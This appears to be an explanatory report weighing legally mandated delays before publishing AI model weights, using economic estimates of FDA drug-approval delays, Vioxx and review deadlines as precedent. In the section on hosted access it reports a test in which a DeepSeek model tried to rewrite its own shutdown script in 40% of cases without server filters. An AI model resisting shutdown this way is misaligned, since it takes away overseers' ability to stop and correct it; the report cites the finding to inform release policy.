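# Weighing the costs and benefits of mandatory delays before releasing model weights

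## What a mandatory delay is and what has to be estimated

A mandatory delay is a legally required wait between the date an AI model is ready and the date its developer may publish the model's weights. The idea appeals to some governments and developers because nobody can undo the publication of weights. A delay gives testers time to look for serious faults, and it gives the people who protect computer networks or public health time to prepare. But the delay also keeps a useful tool from everyone who would have used it well. Whether a particular delay does more good than harm depends on how large these effects are and how each grows as the wait gets longer.

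### Weights, hosted access and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, describes them as parameters that adjust how a model prioritises different parts of its input. The training that sets these numbers is very expensive, but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without repeating it.

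Developers let people use their models in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's own computers, and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. With open weights, the developer puts the weights online, where anyone can download them, run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose. Open weights are narrower than open-source software, since many developers who publish weights keep the training data and much of the code private.

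Hosting a model, unlike publishing its weights, lets the provider keep control after release. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which builds an economic model of the decision to publish weights, notes that a hosted provider can monitor use, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Hosting also has drawbacks, because it can expose users' prompts to the provider and shut people out through price or eligibility rules. Hosted safeguards are not secure against a determined user, but the provider can still control them, and some have a large effect. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model in November 2026 and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Those filters run on DeepSeek's servers, so a person who downloads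 the weights gets the model without them.

Open-weight models come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. Once strangers have copied the weights, they can keep passing them on even if the developer deletes the original. A developer can fix a serious fault in a hosted model for every user at once. With open weights, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the faulty copies still work. Licence terms give the developer little control. Chinese users allegedly adapted Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence forbade it. Even well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning without noticing.

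### Four rules that are easily confused

A fixed minimum wait sets the earliest day on which a developer may publish a model's weights. Such a rule is simple to enforce, but it allows release once the wait ends, whatever anyone has learned in the meantime. If an outside tester finds a dangerous fault on day 20 of a 30-day wait, the developer may still publish on day 30. Only the developer's own decision to hold the weights back, or some other law, would prevent the release.

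A review deadline limits how long the reviewer can take. A regulator with a 30-day deadline may finish on day 3, and the developer can then publish on day 4. A 30-day minimum wait would hold the same model for the full 30 days, however easy it was to clear. The effect of a deadline also depends on what happens when the reviewer misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the review can hold the model for no more than 30 days, but if the developer must keep waiting for a decision, the delay can run longer.

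*Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, includes among its possible policies that an agency could require review and approval before weights are released. Such a requirement may not set any date, so a developer that never satisfies the reviewer would wait indefinitely. A legislature can also combine the power to refuse approval with a deadline. A reviewer who must decide by day 30 but may refuse has much more power than one who can only comment.

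Staged access limits who may use the model at first and admits more people over time. In a comment to NTIA, Anthony Barrett proposed that developers publish weights only after a period of secured or structured access, meaning access on controlled terms, in which no substantial harm has emerged. Commey's model includes a defender-first window, in which selected defenders receive the AI model before its weights become public. Staging affects any estimate of what users lose during a delay, because those with hosted access lose only what the downloadable file would have added, such as running the model privately on their own machines.

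### How long developers have waited by choice

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the largest version, citing the risk of misuse. It published the smallest version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November, 264 days after the announcement. Commey calls this the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. More recent releases have been much faster. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after opening hosted access in July 2026. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on the day it announced the model in January 2025, and OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss that August.

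These were all voluntary decisions, so they give no direct evidence about what a legal wait would do. They do show that it would delay some releases more than others. The last two columns below give the extra days a legal wait would have added if it had started on the date shown and the developer had otherwise kept to its plans.

| Model | Start of the clock | Days until weights | Added by a 30-day wait | Added by a 90-day wait |
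|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Announcement, February 2019 | 264 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Hosted access, July 2026 | 11 | 19 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Announcement, January 2025 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| gpt-oss | Announcement, August 2025 | 0 | 30 | 90 |

The added days are probably overstated. A developer that knew of the rule could start the clock earlier, for instance by notifying the regulator while still writing the documentation. How much this matters depends on when the law considers a model "ready", which also affects how much testing has already happened when the clock starts. An announcement date is weak evidence of when a model was ready or how much it had been tested. DeepSeek may have tested R1 internally for a week or for several months before a release that counts here as zero days.

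### The rules as of December 2026

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, although Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works as licensing in practice. As written, the framework is closest to staged access, with the government as the earliest outside user. The 30 days are a limit on how early the government may get access, and a developer would not have to hold back a finished model, since it could provide a near-final version while it continued working on the model.

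In practice, officials went further in at least one case. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to stage the launch of GPT-5.6, offering it first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government approving access customer by customer. The request grew out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

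According to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, the review guidelines that the US administration had drawn up by August reportedly exempt open-weight models made by US companies. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check the wording of the exemption or the reasons for it. If the report is right, the review covers releases that a company can still withdraw but exempts these open-weight models, whose weights cannot be withdrawn once released.

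The most detailed conditions on publishing weights come from a company, DeepSeek, which posted a twelve-page summary of its policy on systemic risk on 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), from the news site Guancha, reported without giving a reason that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day. It is therefore unclear whether DeepSeek still stands by the text, but several outlets had already described it. The fullest account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), by Cheng Qian of the technology outlet Zhidx. It sets out three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model.

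For a given risk, a model belongs in tier L1 if it is weaker than the strongest available open-weight model, and DeepSeek may publish it after ordinary evaluation. L2 covers models that match or beat the strongest open-weight model but remain below the leading closed ones. For these, DeepSeek must compare the remaining risk with "red lines", levels of danger it regards as unacceptable. It must also test the model without its server-side filters, consider a phased release, get its ethics committee's consent, and add safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release. L3 covers models that match or beat the leading closed ones, and DeepSeek may publish their weights only if the analysis shows a documented margin of safety below the red lines.

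This is an approval process in which a company committee, instead of a regulator, can refuse a release. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the business outlet Yicai, infers that DeepSeek would pause a release and adjust the model if it fell short of the safety standard. Clearance for hosted use does not extend to the weights, so a model could be online for months while its weights stayed private. No published account of the policy mentions a set number of days, but the tiers may still produce a wait because they are relative. A model that ranks as L3 today could rank as L1 once rivals have published something stronger, and DeepSeek could then release it with far less scrutiny. The length of that wait would depend on DeepSeek's competitors. ChinaTechNews points out that the policy relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and that DeepSeek has not committed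 to publishing its full safety-margin analyses.

No jurisdiction appears to impose a fixed wait on open weights. Özcan and colleagues surveyed the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums in July 2025 and described none. The EU's voluntary code of practice, for example, encourages safeguards and documentation before release but doesn't prescribe an interval. Neither the US framework nor DeepSeek's policy, both issued since then, contains one. The survey is sixteen months old and covered only the larger players, so a smaller country could have imposed a wait without attracting much notice. On the available evidence, a fixed wait is still a proposal, and there is no place that has tried it where its effects could be measured.

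### The accounting identity

The effects of a delay therefore have to be estimated piece by piece. Let *t* be the number of days by which a rule postpones publication, compared with what the developer would have done anyway. The net benefit of the delay is

**NB(t) = M(t) + L(t) + P(t) − C(t)**

where all four terms are expected values in one common unit, such as dollars or life-years (a life-year is one year of life gained or lost by one person).

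- M(t) is ordinary misuse postponed: the everyday fraud, harassment and petty hacking that people would have committed with the downloaded weights during those *t* days.
- L(t) is the severe harm prevented because testing during the wait found a fault, and the developer corrected it or kept the weights back.
- P(t) is the harm prevented after publication because defenders used the wait to prepare.
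- C(t) is the benefit lost because people who would have used the weights well had to do without them or make do with something worse.

The formula is true by definition as long as each effect of the delay is counted in exactly one term. The easiest mistake is to count an effect twice. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a model today would cause an expected severe harm of 100 life-years. Testing during a delay has a 30% chance of finding the responsible fault in time to prevent all of that harm, and defenders who prepare could block 40% of whatever harm arises. An analyst who calculates the two effects separately and adds them would report 70 life-years saved. But defenders cannot block an attack that testing has already prevented. If the two effects are independent, testing saves 30 life-years and preparation saves 40% of the remaining 70, which is 28. The correct total is 58, so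 adding the separate estimates overstates it by about a fifth.

Ordinary misuse needs the same care. Commey keeps it apart from irreversible loss by writing the welfare from a release policy *r* as

W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r

Here *t* is time since the release decision, b_r is the flow of benefits, H_r is the flow of expected harm including opportunistic misuse, and ρ is the rate at which later effects are discounted. I_r is a one-time loss that covers only harm from the permanence of the copies that the flows leave out. A wave of phishing emails in the first month belongs in H_r, and adding it to I_r as well would count the same harm against open release twice. In the identity for NB(t), timing partly separates M from P. M includes phishing that the delay prevents during the wait, while P includes phishing prevented after publication because mail providers used the wait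 to improve their filters.

A positive NB(t) means only that waiting *t* days is better than not waiting, and a different delay could be better still. If a 90-day delay had a net benefit of 10 life-years and a 30-day delay had one of 40, the longer delay's net benefit would be positive but 30 life-years smaller. Another day is worth adding as long as the combined daily increase in M, L and P is greater than the daily increase in C, so analysts have to estimate both the size of each term at day 30 or day 90 and how fast it is changing.

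## How economists counted the cost of slow drug approval

Since the 1970s, economists have been estimating the cost of making patients in the United States wait for new drugs. A company may not sell a new prescription drug there until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) traces this rule to a 1938 law that gave the FDA 180 days to block a drug it considered unsafe. Amendments in 1962 required proof that a drug worked and removed the time limit, so a company had to wait until the agency explicitly approved its drug. By 1979, approval took 34 months on average, according to a government audit cited in Wardell's *Rx*.

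### Counting drugs in Britain and the United States

Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs that American and British doctors could prescribe. Britain had similar medical standards and developed many drugs of its own. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, Wardell and Lasagna examined 180 drugs, from nine areas of medicine, that were introduced in one or both countries between 1962 and 1971. They counted in drug-years, where one drug-year is a year in which a drug was on sale in one country but not the other.

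| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs sold there first, among the 82 that reached both countries | 43 | 25 |
| Average lead for those drugs | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Drug-years of earlier availability | 120 | 59 |
| Drugs sold only there by the end of 1971 | 77 | 21 |
| Drug-years of exclusive availability | 256 | 68 |

The other 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year. Britain was well ahead on both counts, and Wardell found much the same pattern when the Rochester team extended the comparison to March 1979.

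Counting drug-years gives a breakthrough and a redundant pill the same weight. Wardell and Lasagna acknowledged that patient outcomes were what mattered, and that reliable data on them rarely existed. The gap also varied by field. Britain had many more heart and lung drugs than the United States, but each country had about the same number of cancer drugs that were unavailable in the other, and none of these stood out as especially good or bad. The comparison also doesn't prove that the FDA caused the gap, since a company may launch a drug first where it expects the easiest sales.

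### From missing drugs to lives lost

The simplest way to estimate the deaths caused by a drug's delay is to multiply the lives it would save each year by the years of delay. Wardell and Lasagna did something close to this for sleeping pills. Benzodiazepines are much safer in an overdose than older sleeping pills, and Britain had approved one five years before the United States did. Wardell and Lasagna estimated from American poisoning records that sedatives and sleeping pills caused at least 3,700 accidental deaths over those five years. In New Zealand, where the national poisons centre had urged doctors to switch, one benzodiazepine made up a third of all sleeping-pill use by 1971. They concluded that a third of the American deaths, or roughly 1,200, were preventable.

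That conclusion assumed vigorous promotion and official endorsement as well as earlier approval. American doctors could already prescribe Valium, a related drug, to help patients sleep, although the rules discouraged it. So earlier approval alone might have saved far fewer people.

The best-known lives-lost figure concerns beta-blockers, drugs that reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart. Defenders of the FDA had pointed to one of them, practolol, as a toxic drug that American caution had kept out. Wardell replied that practolol, "used optimally" in heart attack patients, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year. The article doesn't show how Wardell reached that number, but it depends on several assumptions:

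- Doctors would have given the drug to nearly every patient who could benefit.
- It would have worked as well in ordinary practice as in trials.
- Patients could not have got the same protection from propranolol, a beta-blocker already on sale in the United States for other conditions.
- Its side effects would have stayed small and controllable.

The last assumption looks doubtful. *Testing times* (Abraham and Davis, 2006) calls practolol the first British drug disaster after thalidomide, the sedative that had caused thousands of birth defects around 1960. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) lists about 1,000 British injury claims against practolol and notes that its side effects emerged only after 250,000 patient-years of use. Still, 1,000 injuries over several years would be a small harm compared with 10,000 lives saved each year, so Wardell's case depends mostly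 on whether the 10,000 figure is right.

The length of the delay is just as uncertain. In November 1981 the FDA approved another beta-blocker, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks, and estimated that it would save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer attributed 4,000 to 5,800 deaths to the delay if it began when the decisive trial appeared, seven months before approval. But Wardell had pointed to clinical evidence from as early as 1974, and a seven-year delay raises the estimate to between 45,000 and 70,000 deaths. *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns for less regulation, starts from a benefit of up to 17,000 lives a year and estimates as many as 100,000 deaths. Estimates for the same decision differ by a factor of 25, largely because analysts disagree about when a reasonable regulator would have approved the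 drug.

Gieringer also estimated how many deaths delay caused across all drugs. With advice from medical experts, Gieringer judged that new drugs had reduced annual deaths from stroke, high blood pressure, infections and other diseases by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977. Over 27 years, in a population of about 200 million, this means that each year's new drugs raised the number of deaths prevented annually by roughly 3,700 to 7,600. If every drug had arrived a year late, that many more people would have died each year, or 37,000 to 76,000 per decade. After leaving out tuberculosis at the low end and applying approval times of 8 to 19 months, Gieringer estimated that review led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. By comparison, stricter American rules had prevented 5,000 to 10,000 deaths and disabling injuries.

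The two sides of that comparison use different baselines. Gieringer measured the benefit of American strictness relative to foreign regulators, but counted the harm from the FDA's entire review time, as if the alternative were no review at all. Correcting this may change the estimate only modestly, since a government study had found that four of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States. Using those gaps would give an estimate of 16,000 to 114,000 lives lost to delay.

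A more serious problem is the assumption that earlier approval brings forward all of a drug's benefits. Doctors rarely prescribed blood-pressure drugs for over a decade after the first approvals, until a public education campaign changed their habits, so faster approval would have done little for patients in those years. On the other hand, Gieringer's figures leave out nonfatal illness that drugs would have prevented, and drugs that never reached the market.

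### Peltzman and the drugs that never arrived

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to value those missing drugs in a 1973 study of the 1962 amendments. According to the magazine Reason, he estimated how many there were by fitting a model of drug development to data from before 1962 and using it to predict what would have happened without the new law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports his finding that the law had reduced the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16.

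Peltzman then valued the missing drugs with demand curves, which show how much people would buy at each price. Suppose a drug costs $10 per prescription and people buy a million prescriptions a year. If the buyer who values it most would pay $30, and willingness to pay falls in a straight line to $10, buyers gain ½ × $20 × 1 million, or $10 million a year, beyond what they spend. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, and buyers lose it if the drug never reaches the market.

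But buyers gain the $10 million only if they are right about the drug. If it does nothing, they gain nothing and waste what they paid for it. The 1962 law was meant to prevent such waste, so Peltzman looked for signs that it had removed mainly bad drugs. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective did lose market share over time, as expected if doctors learned from experience. But they made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it. New drugs as a group also held their sales no better once the FDA was certifying that they worked. Peltzman concluded that the law's net cost to consumers was like a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases. According to Gieringer, Peltzman put the costs at $350–450 million and the benefits at about $100 million.

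The weakest step is the prediction of 41 drugs a year. New drugs had begun to get scarcer some months before the law took effect, and Gieringer notes a similar decline abroad. Some companies may have become more cautious on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman had a partial answer, since the number of new American drugs also fell by 54% relative to the British number. A worldwide slowdown might explain part of the overall fall, but it would not by itself produce that gap. Gieringer also objects to measuring health by sales, because worthless patent medicines had once sold very well.

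A waiting rule may stop some products from being developed at all. Peltzman's method covers this effect, but the lives-lost estimates miss it because they compare launch dates. Peltzman estimated the harm from delay alone separately. Wardell and Lasagna cite the estimate that introducing three tuberculosis drugs two years later would have cost $2 billion and caused 13,000 deaths.

### Valuing faster review

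In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency had to act on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within twelve months, later shortened to ten. The FDA could still refuse a drug or ask for more work, and a missed target did not put the drug on sale. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated the value of the law and its 1997 renewal.

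Philipson and colleagues first estimated how long approval would have taken without the law. Average approval time had already fallen from 33.6 months in 1979–86 to 28.2 months in 1987–92, so crediting the law with every later improvement would have exaggerated its effect. They used a regression, which estimates how several factors relate to an outcome, on 662 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2002, accounting for the type of drug, its priority status and the existing trend. Approval times had been falling by about 2% a year. The decline accelerated to 9–10% a year under the first act and was about 5% a year after the renewal. They then removed this acceleration from the model to estimate each drug's approval time without the law. For a drug submitted in the law's fifth year, the estimates imply an approval time of 16 months with the law and 24 without it.

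Next they asked how much more a drug's sales were worth for starting earlier. They had sales data for 1998 to 2002 and filled in the rest of a 15-year sales history from the typical pattern for other drugs. They then discounted future sales, since money received later is worth less today. If *V* is the present value of a drug's sales, *r* the annual discount rate and *d* the delay in years, then delay costs

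**V × [1 − (1 + r)^(−d)]**

At a 3% discount rate, the sales were worth $1,149 billion with the law, about $14 billion more than without it. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a *d* of about five months, which is the average speed-up weighted by sales. After subtracting production costs and the new fees, Philipson and colleagues estimated that companies gained $11 billion in producer surplus, the amount by which revenue exceeds the cost of supplying the product.

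The formula treats a delay as moving all 15 years of a drug's sales to a later date, so with a discount rate of zero the delay would cost nothing. That is reasonable if the drug stays useful for 15 years whenever it arrives. But if a better drug will replace it on a fixed date, the delay shortens the period in which it can sell. For a drug worth $1 billion a year for 15 years, a five-month delay would cost about $150 million if sales are only postponed, and over $400 million if the replacement date is fixed. The choice of assumption could matter even more for an AI model that a better one may overtake within months.

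Philipson and colleagues then added the gain to patients. They could not observe what patients would have been willing to pay, so they calculated two extreme cases. For the high case, they assumed a straight-line demand curve and a constant production cost *c* per unit. If the price is *a* − *by* when *y* units are sold, a company with a patent earns most by selling (*a* − *c*)/2*b* units. Its profit is (*a* − *c*)²/4*b*, and its customers' surplus is half as much, (*a* − *c*)²/8*b*. Customers gain more once the patent expires and competition lowers the price. In this case, the law produced a total gain of $31 billion. In the low case, the company charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay, so patients gain nothing until the patent expires, and the total is $18 billion. In the 2008 journal version, the range was $14–31 billion.

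To compare these gains with deaths, Philipson and colleagues divided them by the value of a year of life. At $100,000 per life-year, $18–31 billion equals 180,000–310,000 life-years. These life-years are converted from dollars, and nobody counted patients who lived longer. In the low case, $11 billion of the $18 billion is company profit, so about 60% of those life-years represent profit. At $300,000 per life-year, the highest value they considered reasonable, the gains equal 60,000–103,000 life-years.

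Philipson and colleagues also estimated the most harm that faster review could have done. Nine drugs submitted after the 1992 law later left the market for safety reasons. The economists assumed that without the law the FDA would have approved none of them, and that none had helped anyone. They then counted the deaths in the FDA's adverse-event database, which collects reports from patients, doctors and companies, and estimated how long each person would otherwise have lived. The nine drugs accounted for 3,252 reported deaths and about 56,000 lost life-years. The gain from faster review was three to six times larger than this harm if a life-year was valued at $100,000, but only about 1.1 to 1.9 times larger at $300,000.

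Philipson and colleagues called the 56,000 an extreme upper bound. It rests on an extreme assumption about how much harm the law caused, and it counts every reported death as caused by the drug. However, it excludes about 16,000 reported hospital stays that did not end in death, and all unreported deaths.

### Vioxx and the deaths missing from the database

In a 2024 reply, DeCanio argued that the missing deaths from one of the nine drugs, Vioxx, were enough to reverse the result. Merck sold Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug for raising the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues had counted 1,349 deaths from Vioxx. The FDA warns against using its database to calculate how often a drug causes harm, since many cases never reach it. Systematic reviews have found that 94% of adverse events go unreported for some kinds of drugs. The drug's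 role in an elderly arthritis patient's heart attack is especially easy to miss, because a doctor has little reason to suspect the painkiller.

DeCanio used a 2005 *Lancet* study by Graham and colleagues, who compared Californian patients taking Vioxx with similar patients taking other painkillers of the same general type. They used the difference in heart attack rates and the number of American prescriptions to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks, 44% of them fatal. That is 38,720 to 61,600 deaths, or 29 to 46 times as many as Philipson and colleagues had counted. If the estimate is right, the database captured only 2–3% of the deaths.

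In Philipson and colleagues' data, each death took an average of 16.2 years of life. At that rate, people lost between 627,000 and 998,000 life-years to Vioxx. DeCanio valued the loss at $32 billion to $232 billion, depending on the death toll, the discount rate and the value of a life-year. Subtracting even the largest estimated gain from faster review, $31 billion, leaves the law with a net loss of $1 billion to $201 billion.

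The new death toll is also an estimate, and an FDA official, Sandra Kweder, dismissed it at the time as the product of a mathematical model built on assumptions. But the method suits the question much better than counting voluntary reports, and comparing Vioxx with other painkillers isolates the harm that Vioxx added. The estimate would have to be far too high for 1,349 to be plausible.

DeCanio's comparison is still unbalanced. It uses health data to correct the estimate of harm from the worst drug, but still measures the benefits of all the good drugs by discounted sales. A drug that really did save 10,000 lives a year, as Wardell claimed for practolol, would save about 4,200 lives by arriving five months earlier, a benefit that sales data might greatly understate. A full recalculation would have to look for exceptionally beneficial drugs as well as exceptionally harmful ones.

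### Would slower review have stopped Vioxx?

The larger problem with DeCanio's conclusion is that it attributes all the harm from Vioxx to faster review. DeCanio concedes that the FDA might have approved Vioxx even without the law, in which case most of the deaths would have happened anyway.

Let *p* be the probability that slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market, *V* the harm Vioxx did and *S* the gain from getting other drugs sooner. The law did more harm than good if *pV* is greater than *S*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *S*/*V*. DeCanio's calculation amounts to setting *p* at 100%. The table shows the threshold *S*/*V* under different estimates.

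| Deaths from Vioxx | Value of a life-year | Discount rate | Cost of Vioxx | Break-even *p* if speed gained $14 billion | Break-even *p* if speed gained $31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38,720 | $100,000 | 9% | $32 billion | 44% | 97% |
| 61,600 | $100,000 | 9% | $51 billion | 27% | 61% |
| 38,720 | $300,000 | 3% | $146 billion | 10% | 21% |
| 61,600 | $300,000 | 3% | $232 billion | 6% | 13% |

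A reader who puts *p* at 20% would judge the law harmful in three of the eight cases, and one who puts it at 50% would do so in six. The value of a life-year has a large effect because it changes the cost of Vioxx but not the gain from speed, which is calculated from sales.

None of these studies estimates *p*. A few more months might not have helped reviewers find the heart risk, because they would have read much the same application, and a modest increase in something as common as heart attacks is hard to detect without a large comparison group. But DeCanio states that Merck understood the risk before approval. If so, a more thorough review might have uncovered it. Philipson and colleagues found that the share of drugs withdrawn did not change significantly after the law, but there were too few withdrawals to rule out a change. Studies of drugs approved close to a deadline offer more direct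 evidence on whether hurried reviews miss more problems.

Slower review could also have reduced the harm from Vioxx without keeping it off the market. If approval had come five months later and Merck had still withdrawn the drug in 2004, roughly 8% of the harm would have been avoided, assuming steady use over about five years. That reduction would have been worth between $2.7 billion and $19 billion, and the top of that range exceeds the lowest estimate of the benefit of faster review. But if the risk was discovered only because enough people had taken the drug, a later launch would have meant a later withdrawal, and most of the saving would be lost.

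The thresholds also leave out the other eight withdrawn drugs, which account for about 34,000 of the 56,000 life-years that Philipson and colleagues counted. Reports may have missed many of those deaths too. Any harm from these drugs that slower review would have prevented lowers the *p* at which the law becomes a net loss. DeCanio's reply shows that the original harm figure was not an upper bound, but because the result depends so much on *p*, it does not establish that faster review was a mistake.

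### What carries over to other delays

Any estimate of the costs and benefits of delaying the release of AI weights must compare both the harm and the release date with what they would have been without the delay. If a dangerous model would pass review on day 90 just as it would have on day 1, the delay does not prevent its release.

The estimate also needs a value for each day of delay, which depends on how quickly people adopt the product. Blood-pressure drugs, for example, spread slowly. Similarly, a downloadable model is worth little on its first day to a hospital that will take a year to install it. The number of people who would have used the weights during the wait matters more than the model's eventual popularity.

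Rare errors are the hardest part to estimate. The gains from faster review that Philipson and colleagues estimated average $62–109 million for each drug in their sales data. On DeCanio's figures, the harm from Vioxx alone offset the average gain from between 290 and 3,700 drugs. If slower review would have stopped Vioxx, an analyst who studied only typical drugs would mistake a net loss from faster review for a net benefit. A good record wouldn't offer much reassurance either, because if one release in 300 were a disaster on that scale, there would be a 72% chance of seeing none in the first 100.

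## What drug-review deadlines show about the harms review catches

How much harm a delay prevents depends on how often extra time changes a reviewer's decision. The welfare studies of drug approval relied on an assumption about whether it would have done so for Vioxx. Other researchers have tried to measure the effect by checking whether drugs that the FDA reviewed quickly, or approved just before a deadline, caused more problems after approval.

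### Why review times can mislead

A simple comparison of drugs that had short reviews with drugs that had long ones can mislead, because reviewers tend to spend longer on drugs that worry them. Suppose that safe-looking drugs have a 2% chance of a serious problem after approval, however long the review takes. Worrying drugs have a 12% chance after a ten-month review and a 6% chance after a twenty-month one. If reviewers spend ten months on the safe-looking drugs and twenty on the worrying ones, serious problems will follow 2% of short reviews and 6% of long ones. Longer review will look harmful, even though it halved the worrying drugs' risk.

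Other drugs bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The FDA gives priority to drugs that promise a real advance, and many of these treat deadly diseases or work in unfamiliar ways. Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008), give the example of Herceptin, a breast cancer drug that the agency approved in 1998 after just under five months. Its label carried a black-box warning, the most prominent kind in the US, because the drug raises the risk of heart failure. Reviewers knew of this risk and accepted it for the drug's benefit. An analyst who ignored what the drug was for might blame the short review for the warning.

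Researchers have tried two ways around the problem. Some adjust statistically for features, such as novelty, that affect both a drug's risk and the length of its review. Others study drugs approved just before a deadline, since the deadline may have influenced the timing of those approvals more than the drugs themselves did.

### Review speed and reported reactions

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, studied reports of serious adverse reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. The analysis adjusted for how many people used each drug, how novel it was, who its patients were and whether it had gone on sale abroad first. The figures below come from AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by the US health research agency that helped fund the work. The 310 drugs drew 96,751 reports of serious reactions within two years of approval, including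 17,797 deaths. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions and 11% more reported deaths. For an average drug in the sample, that is about 37 extra serious reports, six of them deaths.

Grabowski and Wang asked much the same question about 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002 and reached a different answer. They counted reports in the year of launch and the next two years, adjusting for how many patients took each drug based on pharmacy and hospital sales. Shorter reviews were associated with more reports, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

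The two results may be closer than they look. In their main model, Grabowski and Wang assumed that each extra month of review matters less than the one before. When they counted every month equally, a review one year shorter was significantly associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug each year. The average drug had 12 reported deaths a year, so this is a 10% increase, close to Olson's figure, though Grabowski and Wang suspected that a few unusual drugs had caused the result. They found no significant effect on serious reactions or hospital stays under either assumption.

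The samples also differed. Olson included drugs from 1990 and 1991, before the user-fee law set deadlines, when reviews were far longer. Most of Grabowski and Wang's data came from drugs submitted under the law, so they had fewer very long reviews to compare with short ones. A few unusual drugs can strongly affect the results in samples of this size. The abortion pill mifepristone took 54 months to be approved amid political controversy, and it had an extreme number of reports per pill because each patient took only one. Among priority drugs submitted under the law, longer reviews at first seemed to go with more deaths, which would happen if the FDA spent more time reviewing dangerous drugs. That link was no longer statistically significant once Grabowski and Wang removed mifepristone and seven other outliers.

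Ten months of extra review appears to have reduced reported harm by between zero and about a tenth. If Olson's estimate is right and the effect is even across months, 30 extra days of review would change the number of serious reports by about 1%, and 90 days by 3% or 4%. Both studies would barely register a harm that doctors were slow to recognise, because they rely on the voluntary reports that missed most of the deaths from Vioxx and stop counting within three years of launch.

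Grabowski and Wang found a clearer effect from waiting while a drug was sold in other countries. A drug that had already been on sale abroad for twelve months drew 20 fewer serious reports a year in the United States than one that launched there first. That difference is a third of the average of 60 a year. American regulators and doctors had learned things from foreign patients that the company's trials could not show.

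Trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug that seriously injures one user in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that nobody in the trial will be injured. In that case, a reviewer who spent another year on the results would not find an injury. Extra time helps when the application already contains a warning sign that reviewers might otherwise miss, or when new evidence arrives during the wait.

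### Decisions bunch at the deadline

The user-fee law gave the FDA a strong reason to meet its review deadlines, because its fee income was at risk if it missed the 90% target. Once a drug's review had missed its deadline, finishing it the following week did not help the agency meet the target.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tested whether the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated how likely the agency was to approve a pending drug in each month of review. In the table, 1 means approval was as likely as at the same point in a review before the deadlines existed.

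| Month of review | Priority drugs, 6-month deadline | Standard drugs, 12-month deadline (1993–97) | Standard drugs, 10-month deadline (after 1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before the deadline month | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| One month before | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Deadline month | 17.5 | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| One month after | 11.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Two months after | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

(Carpenter and colleagues describe the ratios as relative to a general baseline. But for priority drugs, the figures before and after the law are exact reciprocals, such as 0.057 and 17.5 in month six, so each ratio must compare a month with the same month under the other regime.)

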